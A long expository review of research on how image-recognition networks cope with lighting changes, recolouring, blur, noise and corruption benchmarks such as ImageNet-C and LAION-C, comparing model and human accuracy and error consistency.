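Madan and colleagues attribute these errors to the number of ways a picture can vary. Each category occupies a region in the space of possible settings. A network learns the region's borders from a finite number of examples and gets parts of them slightly wrong. The more settings there are, the more likely a given picture is to lie close to a border.

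A box-shaped region shows why a search can find errors that random tests miss. Suppose a point is near the edge if any of its coordinates is within 1% of either end of its range. With one coordinate, 2% of points are near the edge. With 21, enough to describe the camera and one lamp, 35% are (1 − 0.98²¹), and with 500, more than 99.9% are. The training examples also cover far too few combinations of coordinates to fill the box. The learned border can therefore cut off a corner that random tests don't sample but a search can move directly towards.

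They tested this idea on an artificial task with two categories of points. In one category every coordinate lay between −10 and 10, and in the other between 20 and 40, so a single coordinate was enough to tell them apart. The networks were over 99% accurate, yet the search found an error close to almost every correctly classified point unless the training set was very large. Going from 20 to 100 coordinates raised the number of examples needed almost a hundredfold, and for 500 coordinates even ten million examples were not enough. In one test with 100 coordinates, adding 20,000 of the errors to the training set made no difference.

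In plots of this artificial task, the errors lay next to the border, as the explanation predicts. The researchers could not make such plots for the rendered objects, because nobody can say exactly where a picture stops showing one category and starts showing another.

The low accuracy of the object networks makes the explanation less convincing for pictures. The networks in the artificial task made almost no errors on random points, so their errors must have occupied thin slices of the space. The object networks got between 18% and 42% of random pictures wrong. When errors are that common, a search can find one nearby without any special geometry near the borders. The least accurate networks also tended to have the most errors for the search to find. It would help to know how often random changes of the same size cause errors, and whether the search still succeeds against a network that labels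 99% of the pictures correctly.

The experiment rules out the idea that these networks failed only because they had never trained on that kind of light. However, a setting within the training range can still be unlike any training picture. A scene with four lamps takes 54 numbers to describe. Even splitting each number's range into two halves gives about 18 quadrillion combinations, and the training set had half a million pictures.

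### Choosing harmful colours

Karahan et al. and Geirhos et al. chose the colours for their tests without regard to the network's answers. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) instead looked for colours that would cause an error.

They shifted the hue and saturation of every pixel by the same amount and kept its "value", which is the largest of its red, green and blue numbers. This preserves much of the object's structure but can change how bright its parts look to people. For example, a hue shift of a third of the colour circle turns a dull red pixel of (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) into a dull green one of (0.4, 0.8, 0.4). Both have a value of 0.8, but a common greyscale formula, which gives green the most weight, converts the red pixel to a grey of 0.52 and the green one to 0.64. An error after such a shift may therefore come partly from the change in light and dark.

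Shifting every colour can also produce blue bananas or green skin, so later methods aim for more natural results. ReColorAdv, reviewed in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021), applies one colour transformation to the whole picture. ColorFool makes its largest changes in areas such as walls, which people accept in many colours. The method in *Natural Color Fool* (2022) takes its colours from a library of colour distributions.

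People need to judge whether the results look natural, but researchers have often skipped this step or relied on automatic scores. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people, who judged whether pictures had been modified. The modified pictures came from three recolouring methods and three methods based on diffusion models, which generate images. A method passed if the average rating of its pictures was within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs, and all six failed. GPT-4o, an image-language model from OpenAI, also consistently flagged the altered pictures from four of the six methods.

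A person may see at once that a picture of a dog has been recoloured and still have no doubt that it shows a dog, so these ratings do not measure recognition. Fazlija and colleagues make the same distinction when they define a successful alteration as one where people still give the picture its original label, the network no longer does, and people do not notice the change. A noticeable change matters to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but it does not make the network's error any more reasonable.

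### Real lamps, shadows and image-language models

Changes that cause errors in a digital image may not be reproducible with real light. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a test that projected calculated patterns of light onto a teddy bear, a cardigan, a basketball and a mug. The patterns were meant to make VGG-16 or ResNet-50 give a particular wrong label, which is harder than making it give any wrong label. This worked in 31 of 64 attempts (48%), and success depended strongly on the object. Such patterns are far less common in daily life than ordinary lamps and shadows, so the result is weak evidence about accidental errors.

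Other researchers have used shadows, reflections and laser beams to cause errors, mostly in networks that read road signs. Projected light is too faint to work well in bright daylight, whereas casting a shadow requires a strong light source.

Some studies have altered the light on faces instead. An attacker might want to avoid recognition or to pass as someone else, and the success rate for one goal is a poor guide to the success rate for the other.

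Most of this work tested convolutional networks. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the 2018 renderer, tested image-language models. Their program placed several imaginary light sources in a photograph and searched over their positions, brightness and spread, while a diffusion model redrew the photograph under the new light. The search targeted versions of CLIP, but the pictures it found also made models that write answers, including LLaVA-1.6 and BLIP-2, perform significantly worse. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) extends this work to lighting that someone could set up in a real scene.

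Redrawing a photograph with a diffusion model is a less exact test of lighting than rendering a known object, because the model has no exact record of the object's shape and may change details as well as light. Either change could cause the error. To limit changes to details, Liu and colleagues penalised pictures that differed too much from the original, but they measured the difference with a neural network rather than human judges. LLaVA-1.6 and BLIP-2 are several generations older than the leading models of 2026, which may do better or worse under the same search.

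## 2019 to 2026: corruption benchmarks and training on altered images

Searching for harmful lighting can find a network's weak points, but it does not provide a common measure of how well networks handle ordinary bad photographs. In 2018, research teams still chose their own alterations and strengths, which made their results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C as a shared corruption benchmark, a test set made by applying fixed alterations at graded strengths to ordinary images.

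"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" (2019) applied 15 alterations, at five strengths each, to ImageNet's validation photographs. Researchers may train their networks on other alterations but not on these 15, because the benchmark measures how well a network handles alterations that were not in its training data.

The table lists the seven alterations most related to light and filtering. The error rates are averages over the five strengths, and those for ResNet-50 are calculated from its published scores. On unaltered photographs, AlexNet's error rate was 43.5% and ResNet-50's was 23.9%.

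| Alteration | What it imitates | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Changes in daylight | 56.5% | 32% |
| Contrast | Different lighting conditions | 85.3% | 61% |
| Fog | Fog over the scene | 81.9% | 54% |
| Gaussian noise | Sensor noise in dim light | 88.6% | 71% |
| Shot noise | Random variation in the light itself | 89.4% | 73% |
| Defocus blur | A lens out of focus | 82.0% | 62% |
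| Motion blur | A moving camera | 78.6% | 61% |

The other eight are impulse noise, two more kinds of blur, snow, frost, stretching of small areas, pixelation and JPEG compression. None of the 15 simulates a change in the position or colour of the light, or adds a shadow. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a network can handle the lighting changes that made face recognition programs fail in the 1990s.

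### How the score works

For each alteration, the corruption error compares a network with AlexNet:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five strengths and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The average over all 15 alterations is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

The numbers below are invented, for a single alteration such as defocus blur.

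| | Unaltered | Strength 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 400 |
| New network | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 320 |

The new network's corruption error is 320/400, or 80%. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet at every strength, but it also makes fewer on unaltered pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts each network's error rate on unaltered pictures from its error rate at each strength. Here it is (320 − 5 × 20) / (400 − 5 × 40) = 220/200, or 110%. Blur adds an average of 44 percentage points to the new network's error rate and 40 to AlexNet's, so the new network is more accurate but slightly less robust.

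The same thing happened with real networks. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative score of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better accuracy in general.

### What the score hides

An mCE of 76.7 means that a network's error rates on the corruptions averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's, not that it misclassified 76.7% of the images. The score gives more weight to errors on corruptions that AlexNet handled better. Cutting a network's error rate by one percentage point lowers its corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise, because AlexNet made fewer errors on brightness. Since the mCE is an average, it can also stay the same when a network improves on noise but gets worse on fog.

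Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have prepared the altered pictures in slightly different ways. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported an mCE of 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50, while a later paper that Hendrycks co-wrote reported 80.6, although both networks had an error rate of 23.9% on unaltered photographs. This roughly four-point difference is as large as the gain from some remedies, so it is safer to compare a remedy with the ordinary network in the same paper.

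Hendrycks and Dietterich did not test people on ImageNet-C, which is the most important omission for studying the human-machine gap. They nonetheless called supposedly superhuman classifiers "decidedly subhuman" and remarked that people easily deal with new Instagram filters. People would probably do well on the milder versions of the images but might fail on some of the strongest. They would also struggle with ImageNet's 1,000 labels, as they did on unaltered photographs. Dividing a network's errors by AlexNet's makes it easier to compare networks with one another, but it does not measure how far any of them is from human performance.

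### Remedies that leave the training pictures alone

One way to lower the score is to use a better network. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNeXt-50, a modified ResNet, had an mCE of 68.2, and that a larger version with 101 layers reached 62.2.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" (2019) also tested cleaning up each picture before the network sees it. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on pictures processed with a standard method that evens out contrast within small areas lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) only from 76.7 to 74.5. Removing noise with a filter raised it to 82.1, probably because the filter also smoothed away fine detail in pictures that had no noise.

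Most research has gone into changing the training pictures instead. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes this as a dominant approach.

### Training with noise

The effect of training on noisy pictures depends on how researchers add the noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned ResNet-50 for five passes through the training set, adding uniform noise and rewarding the network for giving the same probabilities with and without it. Mean corruption error (mCE) rose at every setting they tried, and the network did not improve even on the benchmark's other kinds of noise.

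Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) had more success in *AugMix*, training a network from scratch with uniform noise in randomly chosen patches of each picture. The mCE fell from 80.6 to 74.3, while the error rate on unaltered photographs rose slightly, from 23.9% to 24.5%. Patches may work better because the rest of the picture stays clean, so learning fine detail still helps the network. The network did no worse in fog than an ordinary one, whereas Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network had lost a lot of accuracy there.

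### AugMix

The main method in the same paper avoids both noise and blur. AugMix makes varied but still recognisable pictures out of simple operations, such as rotating a picture, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colour levels. For each training photograph, the program:

1. makes three copies and applies a random chain of one to three operations to each;
2. blends the three copies into one picture, with random weights;
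3. blends the result with the original photograph, again with a random weight;
4. repeats the process to make a second mixed picture.

A long chain of operations can make a photograph unrecognisable, and blending in the original limits this. The network then learns from the original's label and pays a penalty if its probabilities differ between the original and the two mixed pictures. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the three sets of probabilities and M is their average, the penalty is proportional to

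[KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M)] / 3,

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The penalty is zero only if all three sets are the same. It grows if, for example, the network is 90% sure of "dog" for the original but only 30% sure for a mixed copy.

The table gives the error rate on unaltered photographs, then corruption errors. The last row adds restyled photographs like those Geirhos and colleagues used to discourage reliance on texture.

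| Training | Unaltered | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog | Brightness | Contrast | All 15 (mCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 79 | 82 | 75 | 65 | 79 | 80.6 |
| Noise in patches | 24.5% | 67 | 74 | 75 | 62 | 77 | 74.3 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 65 | 70 | 67 | 58 | 58 | 68.4 |
| AugMix and restyling | 25.2% | 61 | 69 | 63 | 59 | 52 | 64.9 |

AugMix improved the results in every column, including accuracy on unaltered photographs. Some of that accuracy gain may come from longer training, since the AugMix network made 180 passes through the pictures. Adding restyled photographs to AugMix lowered the mCE further but reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs by 2.8 points.

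Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 alterations to the small pictures of CIFAR-10, to test which parts of the method mattered. An ordinary network misclassified 26.9% of the altered pictures. Training with random chains of operations cut the error to 17.0%, blending the chains cut it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty cut it to 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the variety in the training pictures.

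### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, with its tiny calculated changes, did much less for ordinary alterations. The table averages four networks tested by Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 29.0% | 23.6 points |
| Adversarial | 17.3% | 27.2% | 9.9 points |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 7.4 points |

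The adversarial networks were more robust in the sense that they lost far less accuracy than the ordinary ones when the pictures were altered, but this was mostly because they were less accurate on unaltered pictures to begin with. They scored less than two points higher than the ordinary networks on altered pictures and almost twelve points lower on unaltered ones.

Adversarial logit pairing, a related method that also uses calculated changes, did better on a different measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained this way on sequences of pictures that changed slightly from frame to frame. Its answer was 41% less likely to change between frames than an ordinary network's. Consistent answers are useful in video, but they can still be wrong.

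### Do the gains depend on the test?

Leaving the 15 test alterations out of training does not guarantee that they are new to the network, because a different operation can produce similar pictures. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) illustrate this with motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Training on shifted and overlaid copies of a picture, which look blurred, made networks much better at handling motion blur, although none of the training pictures contained it. Training on colour changes did not help with motion blur.

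They then measured the resemblance. For an alteration t, they computed

f(t) = average of [F(altered picture) − F(original picture)],

where F is the list of numbers in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, and the average runs over 100 pictures. Two alterations are similar if their values of f are close together. To compare a training method with a test alteration, they sampled 100,000 of the method's alterations and took the distance from the closest one to the average test alteration.

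They used the closest sample rather than the average because a few relevant examples can be enough. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, accuracy on impulse noise stayed high until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine operations from AugMix and measured the distance between the altered training images and the test images. For 12 of the 15 alterations in CIFAR-10-C, networks tended to make fewer errors when this distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6 between distance and error rate. Brightness was an exception, and they suggest that their measure may not represent it well because ordinary photographs vary so much in brightness.

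If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on alterations that do not resemble ImageNet-C. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new alterations and kept the ten that differed most from the original 15, including sparkles and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. They set the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one. The table gives each method's plain error rate, rather than its corruption error, and its gain over ordinary training.

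| Training | ImageNet-C | New alterations | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| Gaussian noise in patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Noise chosen to be difficult | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| Restyled and ordinary photographs | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
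| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

DeepAugment alters pictures by passing them through a second network and interfering with its processing. The two DeepAugment rows and the difficult-noise row come from networks with different training settings, so their gains are less exact.

Patch noise and AugMix scored equally well on ImageNet-C, but patch noise kept only an eighth of its gain on the new set, while AugMix kept three fifths. Most of the gain that patch noise kept was on a new kind of noise. With that noise and the checkerboard left out, the patch-noise network's error rate was 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. The patch-noise method mostly just added noise to the training distribution. AugMix and DeepAugment gave some robustness to alterations unlike those in the benchmark, though less than would be expected from their ImageNet-C scores.

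The new set does not seem to be harder in general. Five other models, which did not rely mainly on altered training pictures, showed no consistent loss. But ten alterations are a small sample, and the results varied widely. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error rate by 31 points on one kind of noise and by 2.3 points on one kind of sparkle. LAION-C, a later benchmark for models trained on web images, responds to the same concern that images like the test images may already be in a network's training data.

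This account also makes the transfer failures of 2018 less discouraging. Mintun and colleagues found that adding many dissimilar alterations to training did little harm as long as the mixture also included one similar to the test alteration, so a broad mixture is more likely than a narrow one to help with a new alteration.

### Blur as part of normal vision

An alternative to inventing alterations is to copy the ones that people live with. Most of what a person sees is slightly blurred, because only the centre of the retina has high resolution and the eye takes time to refocus. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight types of convolutional network from scratch on greyscale ImageNet pictures, in three versions:

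- The standard version saw only clear pictures.
- The weak-blur version saw 69.4% clear pictures, 21.3% with a blur of σ = 1 pixel, and a few with blurs of up to σ = 5. These shares came from measurements of people's eyes during everyday tasks such as making a sandwich.
- The strong-blur version saw blurs of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels equally often, to imitate the loss of resolution away from the centre of gaze.

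Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of 19 alterations (the 15 in ImageNet-C and the four extra ones that come with it). Strong blur helped most with noise, pixelation, compression and other kinds of blur. It did not help with brightness, contrast, fog, frost or snow.

That pattern fits the frequency explanation, because the strong-blur networks responded most to low frequencies, which noise damages less than fog and low contrast do. Blur training therefore does more than prepare networks for blurred images, but it does little to protect them against the alterations closest to a change of light.

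Jang and Tong also found that their blur-trained networks came closer to human accuracy across 17 tests of altered pictures, only one of which used blur. They report minimal downsides in performance and recommend blur as a routine part of training.

They do not recommend showing all the blurred pictures first. In earlier work, they found that networks trained on pictures that gradually became sharper soon lost the ability to recognise blurred objects. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, also found little benefit in going from blurred to sharp. Networks trained on a mix of blurred and sharp pictures throughout came close to people in tolerating blur, but barely improved at recognising overall shape.

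### A schedule modelled on infant vision

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, came to a different conclusion about order. Newborns see blurred, faint and nearly colourless images, and their vision improves over years. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of this development from birth to the age of 25 and altered the training pictures to match, in three ways:

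- They blurred each picture according to visual acuity at that age. For a picture 224 pixels wide, their formula gives a blur of about 9 pixels at 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels at normal 20/20 vision.
- They split the picture into waves and deleted those weaker than a threshold, which fell with age, to imitate poor sensitivity to contrast.
- They blended the colour picture with a greyscale copy, using more colour as the simulated child grew older.

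Adjusting the length and severity of the schedule's early stage trades accuracy against shape bias. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on unaltered pictures from ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories.

| Training | Accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.0% | 34% |
| Schedule favouring accuracy | 65.0% | 70% |
| Balanced schedule | about 58.7% | 83% |

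A third schedule, which favoured shape, reached a shape bias of 90%, within the human range.

Lu and colleagues tested the balanced network on 16 alterations. When these were strong, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on pixelation and other defects of image quality. As blur increased, its accuracy on both objects and faces stayed close to that of 20 people tested in an earlier study. It needed less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training and did as well or better on most alterations, though not on JPEG compression.

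These are large gains for a network that lost only about four points on clear pictures. But the 16 alterations did not include brightness, contrast or fog, which blur training had failed to help with, so the results do not show whether the schedule helps with changes of light.

The contrast step contributed most to both shape bias and robustness. On its own it raised shape bias to 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone. Its name is slightly misleading, because the step deletes weak waves rather than simply making pictures paler. Fine detail is usually weak in natural photographs, so this removes much of it while keeping the strong edges of large shapes. The step may work partly as a blur that adapts to each picture.

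To test whether the order mattered, Lu and colleagues trained another network on the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order. Its shape bias was lower, which is evidence that the order increases shape bias, but not that it improves accuracy on altered pictures. Jang and Tong's earlier networks had lost the ability to recognise blurred objects during training. Lu and colleagues' networks may have avoided this because they were shown occasional random blur throughout training, as was the ordinary network.

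*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025), by a separate team, reports better robustness from a similar idea. Its networks learned without labels from object videos that progressed from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp.

### How strong the training alterations need to be

In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, a conference poster, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) found that heavy random noise was better to train on than bad weather, even though weather is a more natural alteration. They trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on ordinary pictures, blur, two kinds of noise, or a mixture that included snow, fog and rain. People and networks then identified 800 pictures from 16 categories that began extremely blurred or noisy and gradually became clearer. Twenty people took part in each condition.

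Training on blurred pictures helped the networks with both blur and noise. Training on noisy pictures helped a great deal with noise and a little with blur, while training on weather effects helped less. The reason seems to be the strength of the alteration rather than its type, because networks trained on milder noise did about as poorly as those trained on weather effects. Training on any of the altered pictures brought the networks' thresholds closer to the human pattern, and training on noise brought them closest.

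A network can find the same pictures hard as people do and still need a clearer view of all of them, so a closer match to the human pattern does not mean equal ability. Parde and colleagues do not give accuracy on clear pictures in their summary, so it is unknown whether training on such strong alterations reduces it. They also tested only blur and noise, which both mainly damage fine detail. Mintun and colleagues' dissimilar alterations would be a harder test of whether these gains extend to other kinds of alteration.

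## 2021 to 2026: models trained on web images match people in accuracy on many alterations

Training a network on altered pictures can make it more robust. So can training it on far more pictures, many of them collected from the web. ImageNet has little more than a million training photographs, but by 2021 some models had learned from hundreds of millions of images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such models still did worse than people on altered pictures.

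### Seventeen sets of altered pictures

The study compared 52 models with 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials. Twelve of its 17 picture sets used the alterations from the 2018 comparison, including blur, noise, low contrast and rotation. The other five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs restyled as paintings, and pictures in which shape and texture conflict, like the cat with elephant skin.

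The laboratory procedure was much the same as in 2018, with each picture shown for 200 milliseconds and followed by a noise pattern. The main change was that several people saw the same pictures, so the researchers could compare human and machine answers one picture at a time.

The table gives average accuracy over the 17 sets, excluding unaltered pictures and any strength of alteration at which people scored below 20%. The human figure comes from Wolff and colleagues, who used the same benchmark.

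| Observer | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% |
| People | – | 72% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50, SWSL training | 940 million | 67.7% |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M training | 14 million | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 1.3 million | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 50.1% |
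| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% |

Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained partly on labels from another network, was about 11 percentage points more accurate than people. The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 sets, including noise, rotation, high-pass filtering and all three versions of the eidolon distortion, where people had led clearly in 2018. People still did better on blurred pictures, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

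More training images helped even when the network's design hardly changed. The ResNet-50 trained on 14 million images scored 9.5 points higher than the ordinary one, but going from 14 million to 940 million added only 2.3 points. These networks also differed in training method, so the number of images may not account for the whole gain.

Other changes to training helped less. Some networks trained without labels did unusually well on noisy, low-contrast and high-pass pictures, but so did networks trained with labels when their training pictures were altered in the same way as those of the first group, so the improvement came from the altered training pictures. Adversarial training made networks more sensitive to ordinary alterations. For example, rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut the accuracy of these networks by about 50%.

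Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have scored higher with longer viewing. None of the 17 alterations moved a lamp or added a cast shadow, so the results show that models had caught up with people on many artificial alterations, but not whether they had done so on changes in the direction of light.

### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different pictures. Error consistency, written κ, measures how far they succeed and fail on the same ones, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

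κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement here means both observers are right or both are wrong. If one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a car, they count as agreeing because both are wrong.

Suppose two observers each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so their expected agreement would be 0.68. The last column of the table gives a made-up result.

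| | Expected if errors are unrelated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 68 |
| Only the first right | 16 | 12 |
| Only the second right | 16 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 8 |
| Total agreement | 68 | 76 |

The observed agreement is 0.76, so κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. κ is 0 when the observers agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same pictures.

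On the 2021 benchmark, κ averaged 0.43 between pairs of people. Between models and people, it was 0.28 for CLIP and 0.21 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had one of the least human patterns of error, with a κ of 0.17.

A difference in accuracy can limit κ. If a model gets 95% right and a person 80%, they must disagree on at least 15% of pictures. Their expected agreement is 0.77, so κ cannot exceed (0.85 − 0.77) / 0.23, or about 0.35. This may explain part of Noisy Student's low value. It is a weaker explanation for the large vision transformer trained on 14 million images, which was about as accurate as people overall but also had a low κ, 0.21.

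On the five sets of altered images where people were more accurate than models, the more accurate models almost always made errors more like people's. Errors did not become more human-like with greater accuracy on the other 12 sets.

Models agreed with one another much more than with people. For sketches, κ was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, although their designs are quite different. Between a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs and one trained on restyled photographs, κ was 0.44 for sketches and 0.10 for edge drawings. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts, features that predict the label in those photographs but fail elsewhere. The silhouette results fit this explanation less well, since κ was 0.71 between the two designs and 0.67 between the two ResNet-50s.

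They also tried to find out why CLIP's errors were closer to people's. The amount of training data seemed an unlikely reason, since Noisy Student had learned from a similar number of images. To test whether CLIP had benefited from better labels, they relabeled all of ImageNet with CLIP and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, but that network was no more robust than an ordinary one. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 instead of a vision transformer also did poorly. Training on paired images and text apparently helped only with the right architecture.

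### LAION-C

The web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so models trained on web images may already have seen the kinds of distortion that tests like these use. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed *LAION-C*, which uses six artificial distortions that they expected to be rare even among billions of web images. The name refers to LAION, a family of public collections of captioned web images.

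Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths to photographs from 16 everyday categories, giving more than 130,000 pictures. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set rather than the training set used in the earlier experiments. The researchers tested 58 vision models, and also ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two image-language models from 2024, on 48,000 of the pictures.

Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials in a dark laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than 12 times as long as in 2021, and then had two seconds to click on a category. They had practised on distortions that were not in the test.

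The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" is the highest score for that distortion among the 18 models whose results Li and colleagues list. In the last row, it is the score of the best single model overall.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: other photographs of matching colour replace each tile | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% |
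| Vertical lines: short coloured strokes replace the picture | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| Glitched: regions and colour channels shift sideways | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% |
| Luminance checkerboard: alternate squares become lighter and darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Geometric shapes: circles, squares and stars cover the object | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% |
| Stickers: small pieces of other photographs cover the object | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% |
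| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% |

The best model, a large vision transformer called EVA, was about 12 percentage points more accurate than the best person and 20 points more accurate than the average person. GPT-4o was also more accurate than the average person and nearly as accurate as the best. Older networks still did far worse than people, with an ordinary ResNet-50 scoring 19.9%.

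The best person's overall score of 55.2% is the average of the highest human scores on each of the six distortions. No individual achieved it, because each person saw only two distortions, with 300 pictures of each. About six people saw each distortion, so the highest score reflects luck as well as skill. This makes the models' lead more convincing than a lead over one exceptional person would be, although the model scores are also the highest from a group, and that group was larger.

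People did best on the distortions that break up the picture without covering it. The best person outperformed every listed model on mosaics and matched the best model on glitched pictures. People outperformed all the models at the strongest level of vertical lines, although the best model was slightly ahead on average.

The checkerboard most resembles a change in lighting of the six alterations, and it produced one of the largest leads for models over people. It divides the picture into a 14-by-14 grid and changes the brightness of neighbouring squares in opposite directions. Li and colleagues included it to test how well observers adapt to local lighting, and suggest that vision transformers may do well because they process a picture in separate patches. But a model that does very well on a regular grid could still mistake a real shadow for part of an object.

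The results for shapes and stickers may partly reflect the models' use of the background. The shapes covered 62% of the object on average at the weakest level and 93% at the strongest. Some models still gave the right answer, probably from pieces of background such as grass or water. The test counts these answers as correct, but a model that relies on the background could misidentify an object that appears somewhere unusual.

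Li and colleagues checked that the distortions had not destroyed the information needed to answer. They fine-tuned a large vision transformer on about 336,000 distorted photographs, which raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. The distorted pictures therefore still contained much of the information that both people and models had missed.

Higher accuracy had not made the models' errors human-like. Values of κ between models and people reached only about 0.4, similar to the range in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now surpass people by using different information in the picture than people do.

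### Whether the models had already seen blur and noise

Training on web images could explain the progress since 2018 in two ways. It may teach models to recognise objects under alterations absent from the training images, or it may only expose them to the alterations used in the tests. Such exposure would still be useful in practice, but it would give little reason to expect models to succeed on a new alteration.

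Li and colleagues give several reasons to suspect that models trained on web images had already seen alterations like those in ImageNet-C. When they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, they easily found pictures that looked like the test images. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, calculated from a network's responses to them, LAION was about 40 units from ImageNet-C and 70 from LAION-C. Modern models also scored much higher on ImageNet-C than on LAION-C when both used the same 16 categories.

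The last comparison is weaker evidence than the others. LAION-C might be harder because its distortions are unfamiliar or because they obscure more of the object, and people found it hard too.

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues noted that CLIP's training data probably included many greyscale and low-contrast pictures, but they thought it unlikely to include many eidolons or pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Accuracy in their tests did not very closely match how common each alteration was likely to be in training data. The best models were more accurate than people on eidolons but not on blur, which is among the most common faults in web photographs. However, the test included much stronger blur than most people would leave in a picture they published.

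LAION-C offers better evidence of generalisation, because a modern model can match people on distortions chosen for their rarity. The evidence is not conclusive, since it is hard to prove that billions of images include no similar distortions, and photographic mosaics and deliberately glitched pictures are established styles of digital art.

A model could also reach the human average without training on web images. A medium-sized vision transformer trained on the 14-million-image version of ImageNet scored 47.1%, about the same as the average person. Another of similar size, trained first on web images from LAION, scored 36.4%, so seeing a great many web images is not enough to reach the human average. The comparison does not show that web images are worse, because the second model also cut its pictures into larger patches and was trained by a different method.

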